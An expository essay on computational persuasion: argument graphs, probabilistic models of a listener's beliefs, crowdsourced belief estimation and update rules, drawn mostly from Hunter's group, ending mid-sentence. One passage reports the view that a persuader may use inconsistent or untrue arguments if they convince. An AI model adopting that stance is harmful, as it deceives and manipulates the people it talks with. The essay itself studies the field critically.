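# Computational persuasion with argumentation: modelling how arguments change a listener's beliefs

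## Persuading someone by argument as a computing problem

Computational persuasion is the study of software designed to change what a person believes or does by choosing arguments in a dialogue. It belongs to computational argumentation, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds formal models of how people construct, exchange and weigh arguments. The usual definition comes from *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change* (2016) by Anthony Hunter, a computer scientist at University College London. Most of the field's examples, like Hunter's, concern health topics such as diet, smoking, exercise and vaccination.

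One of those examples comes from the slides of Hunter's talk *Computational Persuasion* (2016). Only the system presents arguments, as in the dialogues that Hunter's *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2015) deals with. The system asks a user whether a cup cake is preferable to a banana, and the user says yes. It then asks whether the user thinks that, late in the afternoon, a cup cake will bring on a sugar rush and so help with work, and the user says yes again. The system ends the dialogue with two arguments: the rush is brief, so it will not help with work, and a banana gives energy for longer, so the banana is the better choice.

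The system here is the *persuader*, the party that states arguments to change a belief. The user is the *listener* (many papers write "persuadee"). The system's last two moves are *posits*, in which the persuader states an argument, and the two before them are queries. The argument that a banana is preferable is the *persuasion goal*, what the persuader wants the listener to believe. A goal can also be a logical combination of several arguments, and it doesn't have to recommend an action. In *Comfort or safety?*, a later paper on persuasion systems, one possible goal is that the listener accept a particular explanation of a past event.

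Persuasion by argument is a computing problem because the persuader must choose which posits to make. Hunter makes careful selection, rather than reciting every available argument, the criterion of success, and the right selection depends on the listener. The two queries about the cup cake help the persuader make that selection. If the user had wanted the cup cake for its taste, the argument about sugar would not have addressed that reason.

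### Arguments, attack and defence

An argument in this literature has premises, a claim, and a step from the premises to the claim. In the posit about the banana, the premise is that bananas give longer-lasting energy and the claim is that a banana is preferable. The step between them, that lasting energy is what matters at that hour, is unstated. People often leave such parts out, so Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, allow the premises or claim to be partly implicit. They treat a person's belief in an argument as depending on whether the premises seem true, whether the claim seems to follow from them, and whether the claim itself seems true. A listener can therefore accept that bananas give longer-lasting energy and still reject the argument.

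Much of the theory then sets this inner structure aside. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, treated each argument as a bare point and looked only at which arguments attack which. The result is an *argument graph*: a pair $(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R})$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of arguments and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y means that X attacks Y. The cup cake dialogue gives a chain of three:

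- A: A banana gives longer-lasting energy, so a banana is preferable to a cup cake.
- B: A cup cake gives a sugar rush that helps with work, so a cup cake is preferable.
- C: The sugar rush is brief, so it does not help with work.

C attacks B by denying one of B's premises, and B attacks A because their claims conflict. Since C attacks A's attacker, C *defends* A. (The conflict between A and B runs both ways, so one could add an arrow from A to B, but A wins with or without it.) In longer chains, X attacks Y, directly or indirectly, if the path from X to Y has an odd number of arrows, and defends Y if the number is even. Some researchers also draw arrows for support. *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues, 2018) uses them where one argument backs up another with further information.

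Dung asked which arguments a reasoner can accept, starting from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set if the set attacks every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set is *admissible* if all its members are acceptable with respect to it. On the chain, {A, C} is admissible because nothing attacks C, and C attacks B, the only attacker of A. {A} is not admissible because A does not attack B, and {B} is not because B does not attack C. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either, each forms an admissible set by itself, and a cautious reasoner accepts neither.

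### Winning an argument and convincing a person

The system won the argument about the cup cake by Dung's test, but the dialogue doesn't show whether the user went on to prefer the banana.

Dung defined acceptability for a rational agent, who accepts an argument only if they can defend it against every attack. A persuader cannot assume that the listener is such an agent, so Hadoux and colleagues keep the argument graph but drop acceptability. They want to predict what a person is likely to believe, whereas acceptability determines which arguments ought to win, and they note that it has performed rather poorly in some studies with people. The dialogues in *Comfort or safety?* also do without acceptability. At the end, the system asks users how far they believe the persuasion goal rather than computing whether it has won.

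An argument can win in an argument graph without convincing the listener, as an example from Hunter's slides shows. One friend says that John has hay fever, so a picnic in a hay field will be unpleasant for him. Another says that John has taken a homeopathic remedy, so he will not suffer. The graph shows the second argument attacking the first with an arrow, and the second wins because nothing attacks it. But a listener who thinks the remedy is just water will still expect John to have a miserable picnic. The graph omits this objection because the listener never stated it. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, make the same point about doctors, who can hold the winning position on smoking and still fail to persuade the patient.

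Hunter holds that persuasion has no rules of its own, so a persuader can use an inconsistent, irrational or untrue argument if it convinces the listener. One example is the argument that homeopathy must have some merit because it has lasted so long. Such arguments may backfire with some audiences, and Hunter grants that they raise moral and regulatory problems, but the formal framework does not exclude them.

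Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, measured both formal success and apparent persuasiveness in 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine set-ups of three language models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, all well behind the current ones). Debaters wrote free text and, under the formal rules, lost if they conceded the opponent's opening claim or withdrew their own. Crowdworkers compared excerpts for persuasiveness and placed all nine model set-ups above every student. Under the formal rules, a student came first, and the crowdworkers' two favourites came 13th and 14th out of 22. These exact ranks deserve little weight, because each model judged for itself whether it had conceded, which favours models that rarely concede. The crowdworkers rated how persuasive the excerpts looked, and the experiment did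 not measure whether their own opinions changed.

### The parts of a persuasion system

Hunter calls the software an *automated persuasion system*. Hadoux and colleagues divide it into a domain model, a user model and a dialogue engine.

The *domain model* holds the argument graph. It must include the arguments the listener may hold as well as those the system may posit. Argument B about the sugar rush belongs in it, for example, even though the system only asks about B and never posits it. Developers can write the arguments by hand, extract them from existing texts with software, or crowdsource them from volunteers or paid workers. They can also label the arguments by type. Chalaguine and colleagues propose fourteen types for health topics, including risk, cost, obstacle and capacity (whether the person feels able to make the change). "Myth" is a separate type, so the system can identify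 which of the listener's arguments are plain errors that need a forceful reply.

The *user model* contains the system's assumptions about the listener, especially which arguments the listener believes and how strongly. Suppose a student is reluctant to join a programme for giving up smoking and will not explain why. The student may expect to become anxious, eat less and lose too much weight, or to snack while studying and gain too much. A free yoga class would address the anxiety, and a healthy eating course would address the snacking. The domain model contains both replies, but to choose between them the system has to guess which worry the student has.

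The *dialogue engine* runs the conversation. It applies a protocol, which fixes the moves open to each party at each step, and a strategy, which picks one of the permitted moves after consulting the other two models. (Chalaguine and colleagues count protocol and strategy as separate parts, which changes nothing of substance.)

In most of these systems the dialogue is *asymmetric*, meaning that the two sides have different moves. The system may posit any suitable argument in its graph, while the user may only answer yes or no, rate an argument on a scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement, or pick objections from a menu. Hunter illustrates this with a system that suggests an exercise class. The user picks the reply that such classes are boring. The system proposes indoor climbing, and the user picks "too expensive". The system then asks whether the user works. After the user answers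 no, the system posits that the local sports centre runs a free climbing course for people registered as unemployed, and the user agrees to try it.

Systems used menus because software at that time could not reliably understand typed arguments. That reason no longer holds, since in the debates that Robinson and colleagues staged, people typed freely and a language model sorted each sentence into a type of move. Menus can also hide disagreement. Under the protocol in *Comfort or safety?*, a user may tick any number of objections or a single "null" option, which ends the dialogue. A user may choose null because they have no objection left or because their objection is missing from the list, and their beliefs may be very different in the two cases. A user who cannot state an objection may still disbelieve the argument, which is one reason the system needs to estimate belief and cannot rely on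 the transcript.

### Origins in behaviour change

The programme developed from about 2014, mainly in Hunter's group at University College London, with funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public body. Existing software for changing habits offered questionnaires, games, diaries and reminders, and was mostly designed on the assumption that users had already heard the case for changing. Hunter saw a need for systems that argue, particularly with people who lack some piece of information or hold a misconception. The possible uses soon extended beyond health to saving money, insulating homes, voting and not texting while driving.

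Health psychology also supplied a reason to model belief in particular. Protection motivation theory, which Chalaguine and colleagues draw on, predicts health behaviour from beliefs such as how serious an illness is, how likely one is to get it, and whether one could manage the change that would prevent it. If those beliefs drive behaviour, an argument that shifts them may shift behaviour too. But the link is loose, because a belief must first lead to an intention, and the theory of planned behaviour, a related model, adds outside obstacles and the influence of other people. A system can therefore raise someone's belief in "I should take more exercise" without getting them to exercise more.

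The user of a phone app can close it at any moment, so dialogues have to be short and each argument has to be well chosen. Hunter required only that the models let a computer persuade a reasonable proportion of its users, not that they describe how people persuade each other.

### Probability and Bayes' theorem

Predicting what someone will believe means working with degrees of uncertainty, and the standard tool for that is probability. In the exercise-class dialogue, for example, when the user picks "too expensive", the system can respond by offering a free course, but only to unemployed people. It must therefore estimate how likely it is that this user is unemployed. Suppose, with invented figures, that past users divide as follows.

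| | Picks "too expensive" | Does not pick it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of work | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| In work | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells form a *probability distribution* because exactly one of their cases must be true, and their numbers are non-negative and add up to 1. The probability of any statement is the sum of the numbers for the cases in which it is true, so the probability of being out of work is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

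Write H for the hypothesis that the user is out of work and E for the evidence that the user picked "too expensive". The *conditional probability* of H given E is the share of the E cases in which H also holds:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} = \frac{0.15}{0.35} \approx 0.43$$

*Bayes' theorem* reaches the same number from the other direction, starting with how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. Of the users out of work, 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 pick the objection about cost, so:

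$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.20}{0.35} \approx 0.43$$

The theorem is useful because $P(E \mid H)$ is often easier to estimate than $P(H \mid E)$. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, its central insight is that data support a hypothesis that, if true, would make them probable.

A version in terms of odds shows how much work the evidence does. The *odds* of H are $P(H)/(1 - P(H))$, here 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. Of the users in work, 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 pick the objection, so the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. To update, one multiplies:

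$$\text{new odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{old odds} = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

Odds of 3 to 4 convert back to a probability of 3/7, again about 0.43. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the evidence looks. The starting odds also matter. Users out of work are three times as likely as employed users to complain about the price, but this user probably still has a job because most users do.

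So the system asks whether the user is in work. After the objection about cost, two cases remain open. The user is out of work with probability 0.15 and in work with probability 0.20. If the system accepts the user's "no", the probability of the in-work case drops to 0 and that of the out-of-work case rescales to 1. Ruling out cases and rescaling the rest in this way is called *conditioning*. The system can now posit the free climbing course without guessing whether the user is out of work.

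## What the system holds about its listener: degrees of belief in arguments

In the exercise-class dialogue, the system needed the probability of one fact, that the user had a job. Its user model must also cover the user's beliefs in arguments. Most work in this field represents these beliefs as a *belief state*, a probability distribution over sets of arguments.

Each set is one possible answer to the question of which arguments the listener accepts, and the listener rejects whatever lies outside it. Take two arguments from the cup cake dialogue: A, the case for the banana, and B, the case for the cup cake, which attacks A. Two arguments give four possible sets. With invented numbers, a listener's belief state might be:

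| Arguments accepted | Probability |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.2 |
| B only | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Belief in a single argument is the total over all the sets that contain it:

$$P(A) = \sum_{X \subseteq \mathcal{A},\; A \in X} P(X)$$

So $P(A)$ = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and $P(B)$ = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. By convention, the listener believes an argument if its value is above 0.5, disbelieves it if the value is below 0.5, and does neither at exactly 0.5. $P(A)$ differs from $P(\{A\})$, the probability of accepting A and nothing else, which is 0.6 here.

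We can calculate the probability of any persuasion goal the same way, by adding the probabilities of the rows that satisfy it. A persuader might want the listener to accept the case for the banana and give up the case for the cup cake, since someone who finds both arguments good may still choose the cup cake. Only the first row satisfies this goal, "A and not B", so its probability is 0.6, which is lower than the belief in A alone.

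*Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* (Hunter and Thimm, 2014) presents a model meant to fit audiences, such as a viewer who watches a television debate at home and cannot answer back. The viewer may disbelieve an argument that no speaker attacked, or disbelieve every argument in the debate. The viewer's beliefs can also decide between arguments when the attack graph does not. If three arguments attack each other in a circle, the only admissible set in Dung's framework is the empty set, but a viewer can still believe one of the three and disbelieve the other two.

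Degrees of belief also seem to be needed. Polberg and Hunter asked people to rate the statements in two dialogues on a seven-level scale. Most participants used at least four of the levels, and they were reluctant to accept or reject a statement completely. A model with only "accept", "reject" and "undecided" would have lost much of this detail.

### Constraints on belief, and people who break them

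The definition allows a listener to believe an argument and its attacker at once. A modeller who thinks people avoid this can add constraints. Hunter and Thimm study many constraints, of which rationality and coherence are the most useful to know.

*Rationality* requires that a listener who believes an attacker above 0.5 does not believe its target above 0.5. The arguments they believe above 0.5 then form a conflict-free set in Dung's sense. The cup cake listener meets this requirement because their belief in the attacker B is only 0.3.

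Some of Polberg and Hunter's participants failed this test for sensible reasons. The first dialogue opened with the statement that hospital staff do not need flu shots, followed by the counterargument that staff are often exposed to the virus and would benefit from a shot. Several participants agreed with both. One explained that nobody should force staff to have the shot, and that those who chose it would benefit. This participant read the opening statement as about compulsion and the reply as about health, so the two did not conflict.

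*Coherence* is stricter. If B attacks A, it requires

$$P(A) + P(B) \le 1$$

so every increase in belief in the attacker lowers the ceiling on belief in the target. Any coherent listener is also rational, but the reverse does not hold. The cup cake listener is rational and yet incoherent, since 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The excess has a simple source. Adding $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ counts the "A and B" row twice and leaves out the "neither" row, so

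$$P(A) + P(B) = 1 + P(A \text{ and } B) - P(\text{neither})$$

Coherence therefore holds exactly when accepting both arguments is no more probable than rejecting both. A listener who treats the attack as decisive never accepts both, so their beliefs are always coherent in this sense.

But many attacks are not decisive. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2019) describes Jill, who is on an unfamiliar train and wonders whether it will arrive on time. A fellow passenger says the train is normally a little late, but a live travel app that Jill trusts predicts it will be on time. Suppose she believes the passenger's argument to degree 0.4 and the conclusion that the train will be on time to degree 0.8. The sum is 1.2, which breaks coherence, but Jill has made no mistake, because a train that is normally late can still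 be on time today, and the app's prediction is for today's journey.

An example in *smProbLog* (2023) makes a related point using doubt about the attack itself. A person believes argument *a* to degree 0.6 and believes to degree 0.6 that *a* counts against *b*. The probability that *a* holds and defeats *b* is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which leaves 0.64 for *b*. The person can therefore believe both attacker and target to a degree above 0.5 without violating the probability axioms. I think this is a good objection to treating these constraints as laws of reasoning, though a modeller can still use them as guesses about what people tend to do.

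Rationality and coherence have a mixed record as guesses about people's beliefs. In the flu-shot dialogue, people's ratings mostly respected rationality. They respected coherence only about half as often as another constraint, which requires belief in an attacked argument to be at least 1 minus the summed belief in its attackers. People believed arguments more strongly than coherence permits. They respected rationality more often in the second dialogue, about vaccine ingredients, but this was because the material was technical and many participants could not decide. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything satisfies both rationality and coherence.

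### Epistemic graphs

Jill's case needs something that a graph of attacks lacks, because the app's prediction supports her conclusion. Hunter, Polberg and Thimm's *epistemic graphs* add it. The arrows carry labels: + for support, − for attack and * for an influence that is neither. Alongside the graph stands a list of constraints, each of which compares sums or differences of probabilities with a number. The modeller can join these comparisons with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Write T for the argument that the train will be on time, S for the passenger's argument and L for the live app's. Jill will believe T as long as she believes the app more than the stranger:

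$$p(L) - p(S) > 0 \;\rightarrow\; p(T) > 0.5$$

Jack, a regular on the same line, has found the app unreliable. He fully accepts that it predicts an on-time arrival, but this does not affect his belief in T, so a model of Jack would omit the constraint.

The * label covers relations that neither support nor attack can describe, such as the one between Mark's exam grades and his university applications. If Mark is nearly certain of bad grades, he applies only to his fourth choice. With moderate confidence he includes his third choice, and once his belief in good grades reaches 0.8 he drops it in favour of his first and second. So as his confidence rises, he first disbelieves "I will apply to my third choice", then believes it, then disbelieves it again.

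Modellers have a reason to write constraints by hand: a general formula that derives them only from the arrows would treat any two stories with the same formal structure alike. Hunter and colleagues point to an experiment in which people judged two such stories differently. In one, a newspaper reports that the more accurate of two weather services has cut its resources. In the other, a friend reports that the mechanic who is warning you about a used car has made unnecessary repairs.

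Custom constraints can also soften the effect of attacks. Under coherence, belief in an argument can be at most one minus the belief in its most believed attacker, so attackers believed at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 limit belief in their target to 0.1. *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (Potyka, Polberg and Hunter, 2019) mentions a constraint that uses the average belief in the attackers instead. In this example the average is 0.5, so the limit rises to 0.5.

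They then use a stronger version, in which belief in any attacked argument must equal 1 minus the average belief in its attackers, to infer beliefs the system has not asked about. Their example is a dialogue of 13 arguments about university tuition fees. The user rates only the four unattacked arguments, and the other nine values are calculated from those ratings. For instance, one unattacked argument is rated 0.08, so the argument it attacks gets 0.92. Another is rated 0.91, so its target gets 0.09. Those two targets both attack a further argument, which gets 1 − (0.92 + 0.09)/2 = 0.495. Repeating the calculation up the graph gives a belief of 0.19 in the persuasion goal.

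A real user had reported exactly 0.19 after this dialogue. The match is weak evidence for the model, because the four ratings are hypothetical and the modellers knew the answer when they chose them. A modeller who can write any constraint can describe almost any listener afterwards. Prediction requires constraints fixed in advance, and Hunter and colleagues leave learning them from data to future work.

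### One number per argument

The tuition-fee example used 13 numbers, one for each argument. A full distribution over the same arguments needs $2^{13}$ = 8,192 numbers, and every further argument doubles the count. Hadoux and colleagues built a graph of 106 arguments on the same topic for their experiments. A full distribution over those would require about $8 \times 10^{31}$ numbers, more than any computer can store.

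Instead of a full probability distribution, systems usually store a *probability labelling*, which gives each argument its own number between 0 and 1. Every distribution produces exactly one labelling, but many distributions can produce the same one. For some purposes, the lost information doesn't matter. Coherence, for example, depends only on beliefs in single arguments, so the result of checking it on a labelling holds for every distribution that produces that labelling. As Potyka and colleagues explain, the same is true of any constraint that limits a weighted sum of such beliefs.

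A labelling does lose the correlations between beliefs. Two distributions from Potyka and colleagues illustrate this, with the arguments renamed X and Y and each distribution given to a listener:

| Arguments accepted | Kim | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| X only | 0.2 | 0 |
| Y only | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| X and Y | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Kim and Lee have the same labelling, with $P(X)$ = 0.6 and $P(Y)$ = 0.7, but the goal "X and not Y" has probability 0.2 for Kim and 0 for Lee. A persuader who knows only the labelling can tell only that the goal's probability is between 0 and 0.3. Assuming that the two beliefs are independent gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which is close to Kim's value but not to Lee's.

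The loss also makes questions less informative. If the listener says that they accept X, conditioning on that answer changes the belief in Y from 0.7 to 0.4/0.6 (about 0.67) for Kim, and from 0.7 to 1 for Lee. A system with the full distribution can therefore settle both arguments by asking Lee one question, while a system with only a labelling would have to ask about Y separately, in a dialogue that it needs to keep short.

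### Estimating beliefs from a crowd

A system with no data can start by assigning equal probability to every case. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) includes an example that gives 0.25 to each of four cases. If the system spreads probability evenly over all sets of arguments, each argument gets a probability of 0.5, which gives the persuader no guidance.

Hadoux and colleagues instead used a crowdsourced survey. They divided 146 arguments about tuition fees into 13 groups and recruited 80 people for each group through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person rated every argument in the group on a slider from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), in steps of 0.01. No group contained both an argument and its attacker, so that people would judge each argument by itself. This made the individual ratings cleaner, but the survey did not collect the information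 about attackers and targets that a labelling leaves out.

Averaging people's ratings can produce a set of beliefs that none of them holds. Two belief states from Hunter and Thimm's proof about the rationality constraint show this, if each is read as one person's beliefs. One person believes an attacker to degree 1 and its target to degree 0.4. The other believes the attacker to degree 0.4 and the target to degree 0.8. Both people are rational, but their average degrees of belief are 0.7 for the attacker and 0.6 for the target, so the average listener believes both the attacker and its target, which neither person does.

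So Hadoux and colleagues keep the spread of the ratings. They treat a new user's belief $x$ in an argument as an unknown number and describe its likely values by a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The denominator only makes the total area under the curve equal to 1. The two parameters set the shape. If both are well above 1, the curve has a single hump, and if both are below 1, it is highest near 0 and 1. The function $f$ is a distribution over a probability, since $x$ is how strongly the listener believes the argument and $f$ describes the system's uncertainty about $x$.

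The parameters follow from the mean $\mu$ and variance $\nu$ of the ratings:

$$\alpha = \mu\left(\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\nu} - 1\right), \qquad \beta = (1-\mu)\left(\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\nu} - 1\right)$$

If six people report degrees of belief of 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, the mean is about 0.62 and the variance is about 0.005. The matching beta distribution has $\alpha$ of about 30 and $\beta$ of about 19, with a narrow peak around 0.62. If the six had disagreed more, the variance would have been larger and the peak wider.

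A single curve still fails when the crowd contains camps. One of the arguments in the survey was that university education is an investment in the whole country's economy, so everyone should contribute to it. Many people placed themselves near the middle, but others chose the extremes. Hadoux and colleagues therefore use a *mixture* of beta distributions, a method that Hadoux and Hunter had proposed in 2018. A mixture is a weighted sum of several curves:

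$$0.15 \times \text{Beta}(0.12,\, 0.45) \;+\; 0.85 \times \text{Beta}(3.41,\, 3.38)$$

The curve with weight 0.85 is a broad hump around 0.5. The curve with weight 0.15 has most of its mass near 0 and a smaller share near 1. The mixture's mean is about 0.46, so a reader who saw only the mean would think the public mildly doubtful and miss the people who reject the argument outright. The researchers use expectation maximisation to find the curves and their weights, and they penalise extra curves to avoid fitting noise in the data.

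If the system has information about a user, such as a medical record in a health application, it can try to match them to one of the camps and start from that camp's curve. However, each tuition-fee mixture describes only one argument, so the mixtures do not show whether the same people reject both the investment argument and the next one.

### Believing an argument and having thought of it

So far, a probability of 0.3 for the sugar-rush argument has meant that the listener knows the argument and mostly disbelieves it. Researchers call this the *epistemic* reading. Under the *constellations* reading, 0.3 is the probability that the listener has the argument in mind at all. The uncertainty is then about which argument graph the listener has in mind, so the distribution is over possible graphs.

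A persuader should treat the two cases differently. A user who has considered the sugar rush and half believes in it may need to hear that the rush is brief, but the same reply may give a user who has never thought of the rush a reason to eat the cup cake.

*A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) combines the two readings by labelling each argument as "off" (absent), accepted, rejected or undecided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sugar-rush argument is off with probability 0.5, accepted with 0.3, rejected with 0.1 and undecided with 0.1. It is then present with probability 0.5, and the listener believes it to degree 0.3. A single belief value of 0.3 would suggest mild disbelief, even though 60% of listeners who have thought of the argument accept it.

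Neither reading helps when the modeller has left out the argument that explains the listener's disbelief. In one of Hunter and colleagues' examples, a system that is trying to get Rachel to stop smoking recommends yoga classes for the anxiety. Rachel uses a wheelchair and the classes do not suit her, so she strongly disagrees and ends the conversation. No argument in the system's graph mentions this, so the recommendation appears there as an unattacked argument that she disbelieves for no apparent reason. Cases like this are a further reason to keep the constraints optional, since a rule that people believe every unattacked argument would wrongly predict that Rachel believes this one.

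### What exactly does the listener believe?

Even on the epistemic reading, "belief in an argument" combines belief in the premises, in the inference and, for most of these modellers, in the claim. (Hunter and Thimm count only the first two.) The raters in the tuition-fee survey had to consider all three and give a single number, and each rater decided how to weigh them.

The objection is that a persuader cannot tell from this number what to say. Suppose three people all rate the banana argument at 0.3. Ana doubts that the energy from a banana lasts. Ben accepts that it does, but he chooses snacks by taste, so for him the conclusion does not follow. Carla already prefers bananas for their fibre and rejects the claim about energy. Ana needs evidence, Ben needs a different reason, and Carla needs no persuading, although a system that aims to make people believe this argument would count her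 as a failure.

Other formal approaches separate the parts of an argument. *Modeling the Ellsberg Paradox by Argument Strength* (2017) describes two. The first puts the uncertainty into the inference, as the conditional probability of the conclusion given the premises. The second treats the inference as logically valid, assigns probabilities to the premises, and calculates the highest and lowest probability the conclusion could then have. *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) also develops an epistemic approach for arguments with internal structure.

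The modellers reply that everyday arguments leave parts unstated, and listeners fill them in differently. From the same report on the app, Jill concludes that the train will be on time, while Jack concludes only that the app predicts it. A questionnaire about each premise would have to spell the premises out, and so might measure belief in an argument the listener never had in mind. An overall rating lets people judge the argument as they understood it. The modellers add that such ratings are closely related to how convincing people find an argument, which is what a persuader wants to predict.

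I find this persuasive as a defence of using one number to forecast agreement, but less so as a defence of using it to choose a counterargument. For that, the system has to rely on its graph, and the tuition-fee graphs do not record whether an attack is aimed at a premise or at the inference. A menu of objections recovers some of this detail, since Ben can pick the objection about taste if the menu has one. Carla's case has a simpler remedy. Hadoux and colleagues use bare claims as persuasion goals, such as that universities should continue to charge the £9,000 fee, so a listener who agrees for their own reasons still counts as agreeing.

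## Rules for changing belief when an argument is stated or attacked

The system can use a survey to estimate a listener's beliefs before the dialogue starts. Each posit may then change those beliefs, but the system can't repeat the survey after every posit. It therefore needs an *update rule*, a function that takes a belief state and a move in the dialogue and returns the next belief state. The system uses this rule to track the listener's beliefs and to predict the effects of possible posits so that it can choose between them.

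### Refinement

Hunter's 2015 paper on asymmetric dialogues builds its update rules from one operation, *refinement*. Every set of arguments that leaves out A has a partner that is identical except that it includes A. Refining by A moves a fixed share $k$ of the probability of each set without A to its partner:

$$P'(X) = \begin{cases} P(X) + k\,P(X \setminus \{A\}) & \text{if } A \in X \\ (1-k)\,P(X) & \text{if } A \notin X \end{cases}$$

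The share $k$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the system posits A to the listener from the earlier cup cake example, where A is the argument for the banana and B is the argument for the cup cake.

| Arguments accepted | Before | After, $k = 1$ | After, $k = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.675 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| B only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 |

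"Neither" passes probability to "A only", and "B only" passes it to "A and B". Belief in A rises from 0.8 to 1 if $k$ is 1, and to 0.95 if $k$ is 0.75. Belief in B stays at 0.3 either way, because each transfer is between two sets that agree about B. (Conditioning on A would instead lower belief in B to 0.25.)

Adding up the rows that contain A gives a shorter formula:

$$P'(A) = P(A) + k\,(1 - P(A))$$

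So $k$ is the fraction of the listener's remaining doubt that one posit removes. A second posit of A with $k = 0.75$ would take belief from 0.95 to 0.9875. Refining by "not B" moves a share $k$ of the probability of each set containing B to its partner without B, so that $P'(B) = (1-k)\,P(B)$. Both short formulas use only the belief that changes, so a system that stores only one number per argument can apply them too.

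### Four kinds of listener

Refinement changes one belief at a time. An update rule must also specify which beliefs a posit changes and under what conditions. Hunter's four rules do this differently, each to suit a different kind of listener.

The *naive* rule refines by the posit with $k = 1$ and changes nothing else. It fits a listener who accepts whatever the system states and overlooks conflicts. Suppose the system posits C, that the sugar rush is too brief to help with work. A naive listener who believed B, the sugar rush argument, now fully believes C and still believes B.

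The *trusting* rule removes that conflict. It also refines, again with $k = 1$, by the negation of every argument that the posit attacks, so positing C reduces belief in B to 0. But a trusting listener accepts a posit even when they already believe an argument that attacks it. If they are sure of B and the system posits A, they come to believe A completely while still believing B, which attacks A.

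The *strict* rule makes the same changes as the trusting rule, but only if the listener's belief in each of the posit's attackers is at most 0.5. Otherwise the posit has no effect. The *ambivalent* rule uses the same test but sets $k = 0.75$ instead of $k = 1$. It models a listener who is open to an argument but keeps some doubt.

The test's effect is clearest on the full chain, in which C attacks B and B attacks A. In an example with invented numbers, the listener starts with a belief of 0.2 in A, 0.8 in B and 0.5 in C. The system posits A, then C, then A again.

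| | A, strict | B, strict | C, strict | A, ambivalent | B, ambivalent | C, ambivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Posit A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Posit C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.875 |
| Posit A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.875 |

The first posit of A fails because the listener believes B. Nothing attacks C, so the listener accepts it and gives up B, and a second posit of A then succeeds. The order matters because positing C changes belief only in C and its direct target, B. Positing A and then C leaves belief in A at 0.2, while positing C and then A raises it to 1. In Dung's framework the order makes no difference, since A is acceptable as soon as C is in the graph.

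The ambivalent columns follow Hunter's worked example, in which positing an argument lowers belief in the arguments it attacks. The printed definition of the ambivalent rule instead lowers belief in the arguments that attack the posited one, which looks like a slip. Nothing attacks C, so under the printed definition positing C would leave belief in B at 0.8, and the final posit of A would fail again.

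The definitions have these consequences:

| | Naive | Trusting | Strict | Ambivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listener always ends up believing the posit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accepting a posit lowers belief in what it attacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Believing an attacker blocks the posit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A listener with rational beliefs keeps them rational | No | No | Yes | Yes |
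| Repeating a posit at once changes nothing more | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The order of posits makes no difference | Yes | No | No | No |

As before, a listener's beliefs are "rational" if they never believe both an argument and its attacker above 0.5. Keeping beliefs rational is a merit only if real listeners do so. The strict and ambivalent rules also have an abrupt cutoff, since a listener accepts the banana argument if they believe B to degree 0.50 but ignores it at 0.51.

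### Belief after an attack and after a reply

None of the four rules produces *reinstatement*, the recovery of belief in an attacked argument after its attacker is attacked. In the table, positing C had no effect on belief in A until the system repeated A. Hadoux and colleagues needed a rule that covers recovery because their system states its goal once, at the start, and then answers objections to it for the rest of the dialogue.

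The rule gives each argument three values. *Initial belief* is the listener's belief when the argument first appears, which the system draws from the beta curves it fitted to the survey. *Attacked belief* allows for objections, and *reinstated belief* allows for replies to those objections. The system calculates all three from the graph of arguments raised in the dialogue. Because it does this after a sequence of moves rather than after each one, the order of the moves doesn't affect the values.

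The attackers act through a coefficient, the product of one minus the belief in each:

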